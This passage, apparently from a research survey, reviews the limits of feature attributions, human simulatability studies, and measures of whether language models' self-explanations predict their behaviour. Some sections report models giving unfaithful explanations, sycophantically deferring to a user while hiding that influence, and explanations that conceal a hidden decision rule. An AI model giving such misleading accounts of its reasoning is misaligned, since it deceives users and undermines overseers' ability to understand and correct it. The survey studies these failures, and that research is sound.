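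One can generally change a model far from the input to produce any score without changing its behaviour near the input. Under the theorem, the guaranteed rates of correct answers for the two possible behaviours therefore add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves. A score of zero doesn't show that a feature is irrelevant either. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that treated entry criteria with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on the trials' results.

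This is a worst-case result, and the methods might work better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets and tested how well each method predicted whether changing a feature by up to 10% of its range would raise the output, or change it much at all. SHAP was about as accurate as guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME were sometimes much better than guessing on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

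The theorem does not apply in some cases. If the model is linear, the usual methods recover its behaviour exactly. If the change is small enough, the gradient gives the right answer. The user can also test the model directly on many nearby inputs. For ten features and a model whose output can't change too steeply, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of real effects of the size Bilodeau and colleagues consider, with no false alarms.

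*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by examining which models an explanation rules out. Without assumptions about the model, common local explanations rule out too few models to be informative. They become informative if the user already knows that the model is simple or that its output is stable under small changes to the input.

The theorem mostly does not apply to ContextCite, because its features have only two values, present or absent, and its predictions are tested on the same kind of change it was fitted to. Its scores would be much less reliable for a different question, such as how the answer would change if a date in a sentence were changed.

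*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate limit for features that carry nearly the same information. Two equally accurate models may rely on different ones. A ranking that has to put one feature first can't be right about both models and also stay the same after retraining. Retraining a loan model might therefore make income and savings swap places in the ranking without changing the model's accuracy.

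### Which part of an answer to predict

*Removal-based explanations* (2022), a set of lecture slides by Covert and Lee, describes methods such as LIME and SHAP by three choices: how to remove features, which model behaviour to measure, and how to summarise the results. A classifier usually outputs one probability, but a language model's answer may be several paragraphs long, which makes choosing the behaviour to measure the hardest of the three.

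The probability of the whole answer depends on every word in it, so a sentence can score highly by affecting only unimportant words, as can happen with influence scores. For answers about images, Xing and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only the words that depended most on the image.

ContextCite lets the user select a statement and measures its probability given the question, the shortened text and everything the model wrote before the statement. This isolates the statement but can hide its source. If an answer gives the date of a meeting in its first line and repeats it in the last, the model can copy the date from its own first line. Deleting the sentence that contains the date from the text may then have almost no effect on the last line's probability. Tracing the last line to the first, and then the first to the text, would identify the source.

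A language model also assigns a separate probability to each exact wording of an answer. Suppose it answers "The meeting is on Tuesday" with probability 0.6 and "It's on Tuesday" with probability 0.3, and deleting a sentence from the prompt changes these to 0.1 and 0.8. The chance that the model names Tuesday is still 0.9. A surrogate fitted to the probability of the first wording would give the deleted sentence a high score, while one fitted to the probability of naming Tuesday would give it a score near zero.

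To predict the date itself, one could have the model write several answers after each deletion and count how many name Tuesday. With 32 deletions and 20 answers each, the model has to write 640 answers, whereas using a fixed answer takes only 32 runs. Someone, or another model, also has to decide which answers count as the same, which is easy for a date but much harder for an argument or a summary.

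## Whether people can predict a model from its explanations

A linear surrogate makes its own predictions, but a person has to work out what a heat map, or a sentence such as "the application failed because of low savings", implies for another input. The accuracy of the resulting prediction depends on the reader as well as the explanation, so *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) applies the term "meta-predictor" to the human user. It scores an explanation method by dividing the accuracy of people who trained with its explanations by the accuracy of people who saw the same examples without them. If the two groups correctly predict 80% and 64% of the model's outputs, the score is 1.25.

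### Forward and counterfactual simulation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defined two tests of whether people can predict a model from its explanations. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says how the input would have to change to produce a specified different output.

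In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) used a variant of counterfactual simulation that is easier to run with many examples. The experimenter changes the input, and the participant predicts the new output. For example, suppose a model refuses a loan to an applicant with $2,000 in savings, and the explanation is that their savings are too low. The participant predicts whether the model would still refuse if the applicant had $20,000.

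In all of these tests, the correct answer is the model's output, even when the model is wrong. People can therefore do well without understanding the model. If a model classifies 81% of film reviews correctly, someone who ignores the model and judges every review correctly will predict 81% of its outputs.

### A before-and-after test of five methods

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of networks that judged whether film reviews were positive or whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The forward test had four stages:

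1. The student studied 16 inputs with their correct labels and the model's outputs, but no explanations.
2. The student predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. The student studied the original 16 inputs again, this time with explanations.
4. The student predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

Students never saw explanations of the model's outputs for the new inputs, because an explanation can reveal the output directly. LIME, for example, displays the surrogate's predicted probability. In the counterfactual test, students predicted the model's output for an altered input, first without and then with an explanation of its output for the original input.

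Hase and Bansal also balanced the inputs so that the model was right on half of them, which meant guessing the true label would succeed only half the time. Half the alterations in the counterfactual test changed the output. Students had to answer every question, so a method couldn't score well by helping only with the few cases its explanations covered.

Besides LIME and anchors, they tested three methods. The prototype method uses its own classifier, which labels an input by its most similar stored example and shows that example as the explanation. The decision boundary method shows a series of small edits that reverse the output. The composite method combines all four kinds of explanation. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the same answers grouped first by type of data and then by type of test.

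| Method | Film reviews | Income data | Forward tests | Counterfactual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Of the 20 changes, only LIME's on the income data and the prototype method's on counterfactual tests were statistically significant. Even these are uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for LIME's gain runs from about 2 to 20 points, and about one comparison in 20 would look significant by chance even if no method worked. No group repeated the test without explanations, so some of the gains could come from studying the same examples twice.

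The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model gave its output. These ratings didn't reliably predict whether a student would answer correctly. On the income data, the composite method had the second-highest average rating, 5.1, but improved accuracy by only 0.3 points. For film reviews, the estimated effect of a rating of 5 instead of 4 ranged from a 2.9-point drop in accuracy to a 5.2-point gain. The results are compatible with a modest relationship, but they don't support judging explanations by how people rate them.

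### Seeing inside a simple model

Explanations of neural networks are approximations, so a reader may fail to predict the model because the approximation is poor. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* by using linear regressions, whose coefficients describe exactly how they compute their outputs. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments and predicted prices, except for one unusual apartment.

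In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best, but those who saw all eight coefficients did worse than people who saw no coefficients. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same results.

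Being able to predict the model didn't help people use it. On ordinary apartments, participants followed the clear two-feature model no more closely than the eight-feature black box, although following either model exactly would have improved their estimates on average.

Seeing the coefficients even made some mistakes harder to correct. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who saw the coefficients corrected this error less than those who didn't. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which people estimated prices before seeing the model. It returned in the fourth, but nearly disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. An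 explanation can therefore help people predict a model's outputs without helping them notice when the model is wrong.

### Explanations that give away the answer

Hase and Bansal kept the explained inputs separate from the test inputs in their forward test. If the observer instead sees an explanation of the very output to be predicted, success may show only that the explanation contained the answer. Suppose a model is asked what tired marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and it answers "exhaustion". Two possible explanations are:

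- "The answer is exhaustion."
- "The model picks the option closest in meaning to a word in the question, here 'fatigued'."

Both let an observer predict this answer, but only the second could help with another question.

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed a score that controls for this kind of leakage. They use a small language model as an observer that predicts each output from the input alone, from the explanation alone and from both. An explanation counts as leaking if the observer can correctly predict the output from the explanation alone. For the leaking and non-leaking groups separately, they measure how much adding the explanation to the input improves the observer's accuracy. The score is the unweighted average of the two improvements.

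For example, suppose 900 of 1,000 explanations leak. Those 900 raise accuracy from 90% to 99%, and the other 100 lower it from 70% to 60%. The overall gain is 7.1 points, but the adjusted score is (9 − 10)/2 = −0.5, because the explanations helped only when they gave away the answer.

The adjustment made a large difference on a set of commonsense questions. The observer predicted 92.3% of one tested model's answers when given that model's explanations, and 90.1% of human answers when given explanations written by people. The adjusted scores were −1.3 for the model and 14.7 for people.

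A good explanation often states its conclusion, so leakage isn't necessarily a fault. The observer classed about 85% of the human explanations for the commonsense questions as leaking, and about 97% of those for a second task, which asked how two sentences were logically related. On the second task, the remaining 3% of examples determine half the score, which makes it sensitive to mistakes in sorting them. Such mistakes were common. When three of the researchers took the observer's role for 600 examples, they could guess the answer from the explanation in 87 of the 214 cases that the language model had classed as non-leaking.

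Leakage also affected people's opinions of the explanations. In 902 ratings by crowdworkers, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the observer could guess the answer from the explanation alone. The adjusted scores correlated poorly with the ratings.

### Explanations as teaching material

Taking the explanations away before the test also prevents leakage. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compare this to an applicant who studies a university's past admission decisions and the committee's reasons, then predicts new decisions without seeing any reasons. A reason such as "we received too many applications" wouldn't help the applicant make those predictions.

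In the main experiments, the teacher is a network that classifies film reviews, and the student is another network that learns to imitate it. One student trains on the teacher's outputs alone, and another also gets explanations, which highlight 10% of the words in each training review. The value of the explanations is how much they increase the share of new reviews that the student classifies the same way as the teacher.

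The student can use the highlights to guide its attention, or it can learn to predict them as an additional task. The table shows the agreement for two of the students. The BERT student used the first method, and the BiLSTM student, an older type of network that reads text in both directions, used the second.

| Words highlighted in training | BERT student, 1,000 reviews | BiLSTM student, 4,000 reviews |
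|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 71.1% |
| Random words | 90.6% | 75.8% |
| A code for the teacher's answer | 82.8% | 77.4% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 77.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 78.8% |
| The teacher's attention weights | 93.9% | 78.1% |

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline input to the actual one. The code highlighted the first tenth of a review if the teacher's answer was positive and the next tenth if it was negative. This code would get a perfect score if the student saw the explanations during the test, but here it made the BERT student much worse.

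The BiLSTM results are less clear because even random highlights and the code appeared to help, although neither gain was statistically significant. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the additional training task rather than from information about the teacher in the highlights. LIME's gain for this student shrinks from 6.0 points to 1.3 when measured against random highlights.

Across the students tested, attention weights generally did best, while LIME was among the least effective methods. But LIME came first on two tests that measure how the teacher's output changes when words are removed. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to LIME fitting its surrogate on texts with words removed.

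It is unclear whether these rankings apply to people. Pruthi and colleagues also had 30 crowdworkers study 40 reviews with highlighted words and then predict the teacher's outputs for 20 reviews without highlights. Average accuracy was 68% after highlighting with LIME, 69% with attention weights and 75% with random words. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the experiment was too small to rank the methods. Still, there was no sign that explanations that were better for networks were also better for people.

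### What a failed prediction shows

*A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) points out that simulation tests measure an explanation's faithfulness together with many aspects of how easy it is to understand. This is convenient for comparing methods, but it makes a failure hard to interpret, because a reader can predict wrongly if the explanation is false or if it is true but too hard to use.

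If an explanation has a formula, we can tell these causes apart by calculating what the formula predicts. Suppose a model gives a loan a probability of 0.3 and the reader expects 0.8. The explanation is wrong if its formula also gives 0.8, and the reader has misused it if the formula gives 0.3. In the apartment experiments the formula was exactly right, so people who saw eight coefficients guessed poorly because the coefficients were hard to use.

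An explanation can also be true and easy to understand but not cover the new case. One of Hase and Bansal's test reviews began "A bittersweet film", and the anchor for its positive classification was the single word "bittersweet". The altered review had "teary" in its place, so the anchor no longer applied and the reader had to guess. The model's output changed to negative, which only 7 of 13 students across the methods predicted after seeing explanations.

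How much of an explanation a reader can use also depends on the time available. In a synthetic study, *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) found that explanations with few features were best for forward simulation under time pressure, but that more faithful explanations did equally well without it.

Explanations in ordinary language have no formula to check, and readers may disagree about what they imply. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) gives the example of an explanation that compares the lifespans of two animals. Some annotators thought it let them predict the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", but others disagreed because it gave neither animal's lifespan.

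A successful prediction can also be misleading if the explanation mainly helps the reader solve the task. Hong and Roth ran experiments with a language model as the observer. Giving it step-by-step reasoning written by Llama 3 increased its rate of exact predictions by 24.0 percentage points for Llama 3's answers and by an average of 18.2 points for other models' answers, so most of the benefit wasn't specific to Llama 3.

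A small study with people found much less benefit. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions, with and without seeing its explanation of its original answer. Accuracy was 61.4% without the explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference of 14 correct predictions out of 700 that could be due to chance. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

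People's accuracy depended more on how the question was altered than on whether they saw an explanation. Without explanations, they were right 82% of the time when the alteration changed a word such as "all" to "some", but only 36% of the time when it reversed an assumption behind the question. Explanations raised these figures to 84% and 40%, the second still worse than a coin flip. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible but irrelevant detail. One reasoned that the model would call police work dangerous because, in its explanation, it had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs.

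## Whether a language model's own explanations predict its behaviour

The 28 volunteers in Hong and Roth's experiment were hardly better at predicting GPT-4's answers when they could read its explanations. Most such tests use other language models as the predictors, which lets researchers check thousands of explanations. These tests examine self-explanations, a model's own written accounts of why it gave an answer. A model can write one after answering (a post-hoc explanation) or reason step by step before answering (a chain of thought).

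### Precision and generality

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Yanda Chen and colleagues argued that a model's explanation of one answer should let people predict its answers to other questions, a property they call counterfactual simulatability. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and gives as its reason that all birds can fly. Readers will then expect it to answer that penguins can fly. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled readers about the model, even though that answer is correct.

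The test has three steps:

1. A language model writes follow-up questions related to the explanation.
2. People decide which answer, if any, the explanation implies for each question, and discard the questions with no implied answer.
3. The model under study answers the remaining questions.

An explanation's precision is the share of follow-up questions on which the model gives the answer the explanation implies, counting only questions for which it implies one. If an explanation implies answers to six questions and the model gives five of them, its precision is about 0.83. Generality is one minus the average similarity between pairs of these questions. "Humans do not eat meat" is more general than "Muslims do not eat pork" because it implies answers to more varied questions.

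In one case, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, rarely eat pork. But when the researchers asked whether pork belly would be hard to find there, it said no.

On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. Chains of thought were not clearly more precise than post-hoc explanations. When a model had to justify the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure does detect bad explanations. People's ratings of an explanation's correctness and coherence had almost no correlation with its precision (0.01, compared with 0.39 between raters). Training models to write explanations that people like might therefore not make the explanations more informative.

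A precision of 80% is hard to interpret, because the 2023 study didn't measure how well people would have predicted the same answers without the explanations. The measure also assumes short answers. If a model's explanation is that its summaries focus on named people and places, many different summaries of the next document would fit. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) lets an explanation imply a set of possible outputs, and counts a prediction as right if the actual output is in that set. It uses only inputs for which the explanation narrows the possible outputs, so that vague explanations don't score well.

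### Normalized simulatability gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added the missing baseline. A predictor sees a question, the answer that the model under study gave, and a similar second question. It predicts the model's answer to the second question, once without the model's explanation of its first answer and once with it. The normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is

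NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 0.80 to 0.85, the NSG is 0.05/0.20 = 0.25, so they remove a quarter of the errors. The same gain from a baseline of 0.60 would give an NSG of 0.125. A negative NSG means the explanations made the predictions worse. The measure is unstable when the baseline is very high. At a baseline of 0.98, a change of one percentage point in accuracy moves the NSG by 0.5.

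Mayne and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven data sets. Six consist of records, such as those of patients who may have heart disease or bank customers who may open a deposit. They turned each record into a short description and asked for a yes-or-no prediction. The second question in a pair came from another record in the same data set that differed from the first in at most two features. Earlier methods had edited one feature at a time, which can produce impossible records, such as one of a woman in her thirties who reached menopause after 40. The seventh data set, Moral Machines, consists of dilemmas about self-driving cars.

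They tested 18 models, including the leading ones of late 2025, and averaged the results over five predictors. Explanations helped the predictors for every model, with NSGs from 11% to 37%. The table shows the predictors' accuracy for six of the models.

| Model explained | Without explanations | With explanations | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.2% | 80.3% | 29% |
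| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28% |

The gain rose with size among the Qwen 3 models, but larger proprietary models did no better than smaller ones. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen 3 32B, a predictor that always predicted the most likely answer would reach an NSG of 78%. The measured NSG was 36%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

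NSG also varied widely between tasks. It was 43% for predicting diabetes but only 6% for the moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made their behaviour harder to predict. Gemma 3 12B, for example, had an NSG of −30% on the dilemmas.

### Explanations that misled every predictor

For 5–15% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and its explanation cited the equal numbers and the principle of not taking active measures. The second version swapped the men and the women. GPT-5.2 then chose to swerve, contrary to that principle, so its choice killed the men both times. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same pair.

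Mayne and colleagues call such cases "highly misleading", which is probably too strong for some of them. They counted every case in which all five predictors were wrong with the explanation, but some may have been just as wrong without it. Most cases also don't look like attempts to hide a bias. In the income data, changing a person's race, sex or age made these failures no more common. In the breast cancer data, they were 1.8 times as common when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. Models may simply be bad at describing how they use some features.

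### Explaining unexpected behaviour

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) reports a much less favourable result. The researchers studied odd behaviour in response to real users' prompts. In one example, Gemma 3 27B was explaining a script that contained a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the function returns 2 to 11. When the researchers' system renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", only one response in 30 was wrong, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

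An AI agent found thousands of such cases. For each one, it made 5–15 edits to the prompt and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether an edit would change the behaviour. The right answer was "yes" if the rate changed by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if it changed by at most 15. They left out edits with effects in between.

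They then asked Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B why they had behaved as they did, and gave these explanations to five predictors, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. None of the predictors did better with the explanations than with the conversation alone.

Karvonen and colleagues then trained both models on the agent's findings, so that each explanation listed causes and the edits that would test them. The new explanations helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate. According to the researchers, the trained models described specific edits confidently but were often wrong. A strong predictor could already do well from the conversation, so relying on these explanations could lower its accuracy more.

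### Why the two results differ

The choice of model can't fully explain the conflict, because both studies included Qwen 3 8B. Its explanations had an NSG of 29% on the data sets but gave no benefit on unexpected behaviour. Only Mayne and colleagues let it reason before answering, but the Gemma 3 models in their experiments didn't reason first and their explanations still helped.

The strength of the predictors explains part of the difference between the studies' results. In Mayne and colleagues' study, explanations raised the accuracy of the two strongest predictors by about 5 percentage points and that of the other three by 11 or 12. But Karvonen and colleagues saw no benefit from untrained explanations even with weak predictors, so something else must matter too.

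Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the main difference is the task. A patient record lists about ten features, and an explanation need only cover which ones mattered and in what direction. A long conversation contains many possible causes, and the explanation may leave out the one that the edit changes. The screening also favoured strange-looking behaviour, whose causes are probably harder to guess. But people often ask why a model did something because its behaviour was strange.

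The questions also differed. Mayne and colleagues used pairs of records that differed in ordinary ways, and their predictors had to predict the model's answer. Karvonen and colleagues used only edits that the agent had selected as worth testing. Even the edits that changed nothing therefore looked plausible, and an explanation had to distinguish the real causes from the other plausible ones.

Some of Mayne and colleagues' results suggest that the task matters. NSG fell from about 35% for both models on the main data to 9% for Qwen 3 32B and 3% for Gemma 3 27B on written questions about social stereotypes, with edits made by a language model. The large gains may therefore be specific to decisions based on a short list of features. Testing the same explanations and predictors on both kinds of task would give a clearer answer.

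### Whether models know more about themselves

An explanation could help a predictor without containing the model's real reasons, because almost any argument for the original answer might make the predictor more likely to expect that answer again. When a model's answer stayed the same, Mayne and colleagues' predictors wrongly expected a change in 17–39% of cases without explanations and in 12–20% with them.

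To control for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The five model families' average NSGs were 30–36% with their own explanations and 28–33% with the substitutes, and each family's average fell by 1.7 to 4.3 points. Self-explanations therefore had a consistent advantage, but around nine tenths of the gain remained when another model wrote the explanation.

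In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave the company soon. GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short time there, while Sonnet stressed low pay, a junior position, age and education. GPT-5.2 gave a different answer for a second employee, who had more education and had been there longer. All five predictors expected this change after reading GPT-5.2's explanation, but none did after reading Sonnet's.

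Mayne and colleagues interpret the advantage as privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about a model that an outside observer can't get from its answers. A simpler possibility is that a model which habitually gives weight to time in a job also tends to mention it in its explanations, without having inspected its own reasoning.

Karvonen and colleagues tested for self-knowledge more directly. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on identical data about how edits changed Qwen's behaviour, and then did the same with data about Llama's. A model with special access to itself should predict its own behaviour better than the other model does, but neither did. However, the test used yes-or-no predictions after training, so it doesn't rule out a small advantage in written explanations.

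### People, predictors and types of explanation

In their January 2026 study, Hong and Roth also used two language models as predictors. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points on average, the stronger model's by about 15, and people's by only 2. Unlike people, the models could decline to guess, so some of their gain may come from answering more often. On the questions both answered, the model and human predictions agreed only about 60% of the time. Large gains for a model are therefore weak evidence that explanations would help people.

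The effect of explanations also varied with the type of follow-up question. Explanations changed people's accuracy by between −2 and +1 points on three sets of questions written freely by language models, and raised it by 2 to 6 points on four kinds of controlled edit, such as replacing a word with a synonym or adding a relevant fact. Each figure comes from only 100 questions, so the differences may be due to chance. But the language models' gains also varied with the type of question, and no type consistently gave the largest gain.

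Hong and Roth's June 2026 study measured how much the most influential sentence of a passage helps a predictor, and also tested self-explanations. The predictor was GPT-5 mini, and some of the questions had no answer in the passage. The table shows the change in the share of exactly correct predictions for three small models, in percentage points.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
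|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence, quoted | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Most influential evidence, reworded by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Post-hoc explanation | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Chain of thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Quoting a sentence helped much more than the model's own post-hoc explanation, and fluent rewording removed most of the benefit. Chains of thought helped most, but this may reveal little about the model, because a chain of thought can include facts that GPT-5 mini could have found by reading the passage more carefully. In one case, the follow-up question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without the explanation, GPT-5 mini predicted a date. With the chain of thought, which noted that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

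Other studies found no such advantage for chains of thought. They were about as useful as post-hoc explanations in the 2023 study and in Hong and Roth's January study. For the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations written for the user worked better than the reasoning before the answer, although the reasoning was over five times as long on average. The best type of explanation probably depends on whether the predictor needs help with the task itself.

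### Training models to be predictable

Researchers can also train models to improve on a measure of how well their explanations support predictions. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this for chains of thought. They inserted cues such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X" into multiple-choice questions, and rewarded reasoning that let a predictor work out what the model would have answered without the cue. When the reasoning did not allow this, the model rewrote it to say whether the cue had influenced the answer, and was then trained on the new version.

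In one example, a user asked whether eating a husband's last donut was wrong and suggested that it wasn't. The model deferred to the user both before and after training. Before training, its reasoning noted the user's opinion but didn't state that the opinion had influenced its answer. After training, it reasoned that the act would usually count as wrong, then wrote that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective".

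Hase and Potts scored the predictor by combining how often it detected a cue's influence with how often it avoided false alarms. Training raised this score by 31 to 48 points on four data sets. On one of them, the predictor detected 87% of the influenced answers, up from 12%, with a false alarm rate below 3%.

Training models on more varied follow-up questions raised the predictor's accuracy on those questions by only about 2 points. On two of the four data sets, a predictor that never saw the reasoning improved as well. On those two, the model's answers had become more consistent, but its explanations hadn't become more informative.

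What the models learned carried over to new cues that favoured an answer, but barely to cues against one, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. It also did not carry over between the planted cues and the varied questions. A model that has learned to admit one kind of influence may therefore still leave out others.

Karvonen and colleagues had more success when they trained models only to say whether a given edit would change their behaviour. The training improved predictions on new kinds of prompts and on planted cues. On new cases of unexpected behaviour, the trained models were about as accurate as Opus 4.8. But someone has to propose the edit first, and anyone who can do that can usually make the edit and see what the model does. An open-ended explanation would be more useful because it could reveal a cause that nobody had thought of.

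### Predictive value as evidence of faithfulness

Mayne and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation should make a model easier to predict, because it reveals the criteria behind a decision and the model applies similar criteria to similar inputs. But better prediction is evidence of faithfulness only to the extent that an unfaithful explanation would have helped less. This evidence concerns the model's behaviour, since an accurate rule about outputs may not describe the mechanism that produces them.

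One objection is that predictors use their own knowledge, so an explanation can help by teaching them about the task, as with the Office of Eastern Medicine. Swapping in another model's explanation measures how much of the gain arises this way, and so far it has been most of the gain. Another safeguard is to choose questions that the predictor would get wrong using its own knowledge. Hase and Potts kept only those varied follow-up questions on which the model and the predictor disagreed about the correct answer. On two of the data sets, the reasoning then added just 1.5 points before training, though these questions were also more open-ended than those about patient records.

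NSG also fell steadily as Mayne and colleagues let the two inputs differ in more features. Answers to questions about more distant inputs depend on beliefs that the explanation doesn't include. A model might explain that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. To predict whether it thinks a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, we would also need to know what it believes a dollar bill weighs. A wrong prediction here doesn't show that the explanation was unfaithful. Questions about closer inputs avoid this problem, but they test only a small part of what an explanation implies. For example, the explanation "all birds can fly" could pass every test that involves eagles and hawks. Researchers should therefore report results at several distances and state which ones matter for the intended use.

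Averages can also hide rare failures. Suppose a model decides 980 of 1,000 loan applications by income and savings and the other 20 by the applicant's surname, but always cites income and savings. If these explanations raise the number of correct predictions from 800 to 950, the NSG is 0.75, even though the explanation is false for all 20 applications decided by surname. To find those applications, an auditor would have to change surnames deliberately, because the explanations never mention them. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that NSG measures average performance and may not give enough assurance where safety is critical. Their data also give models no obvious incentive to conceal anything, so the results may not apply where such an incentive exists.
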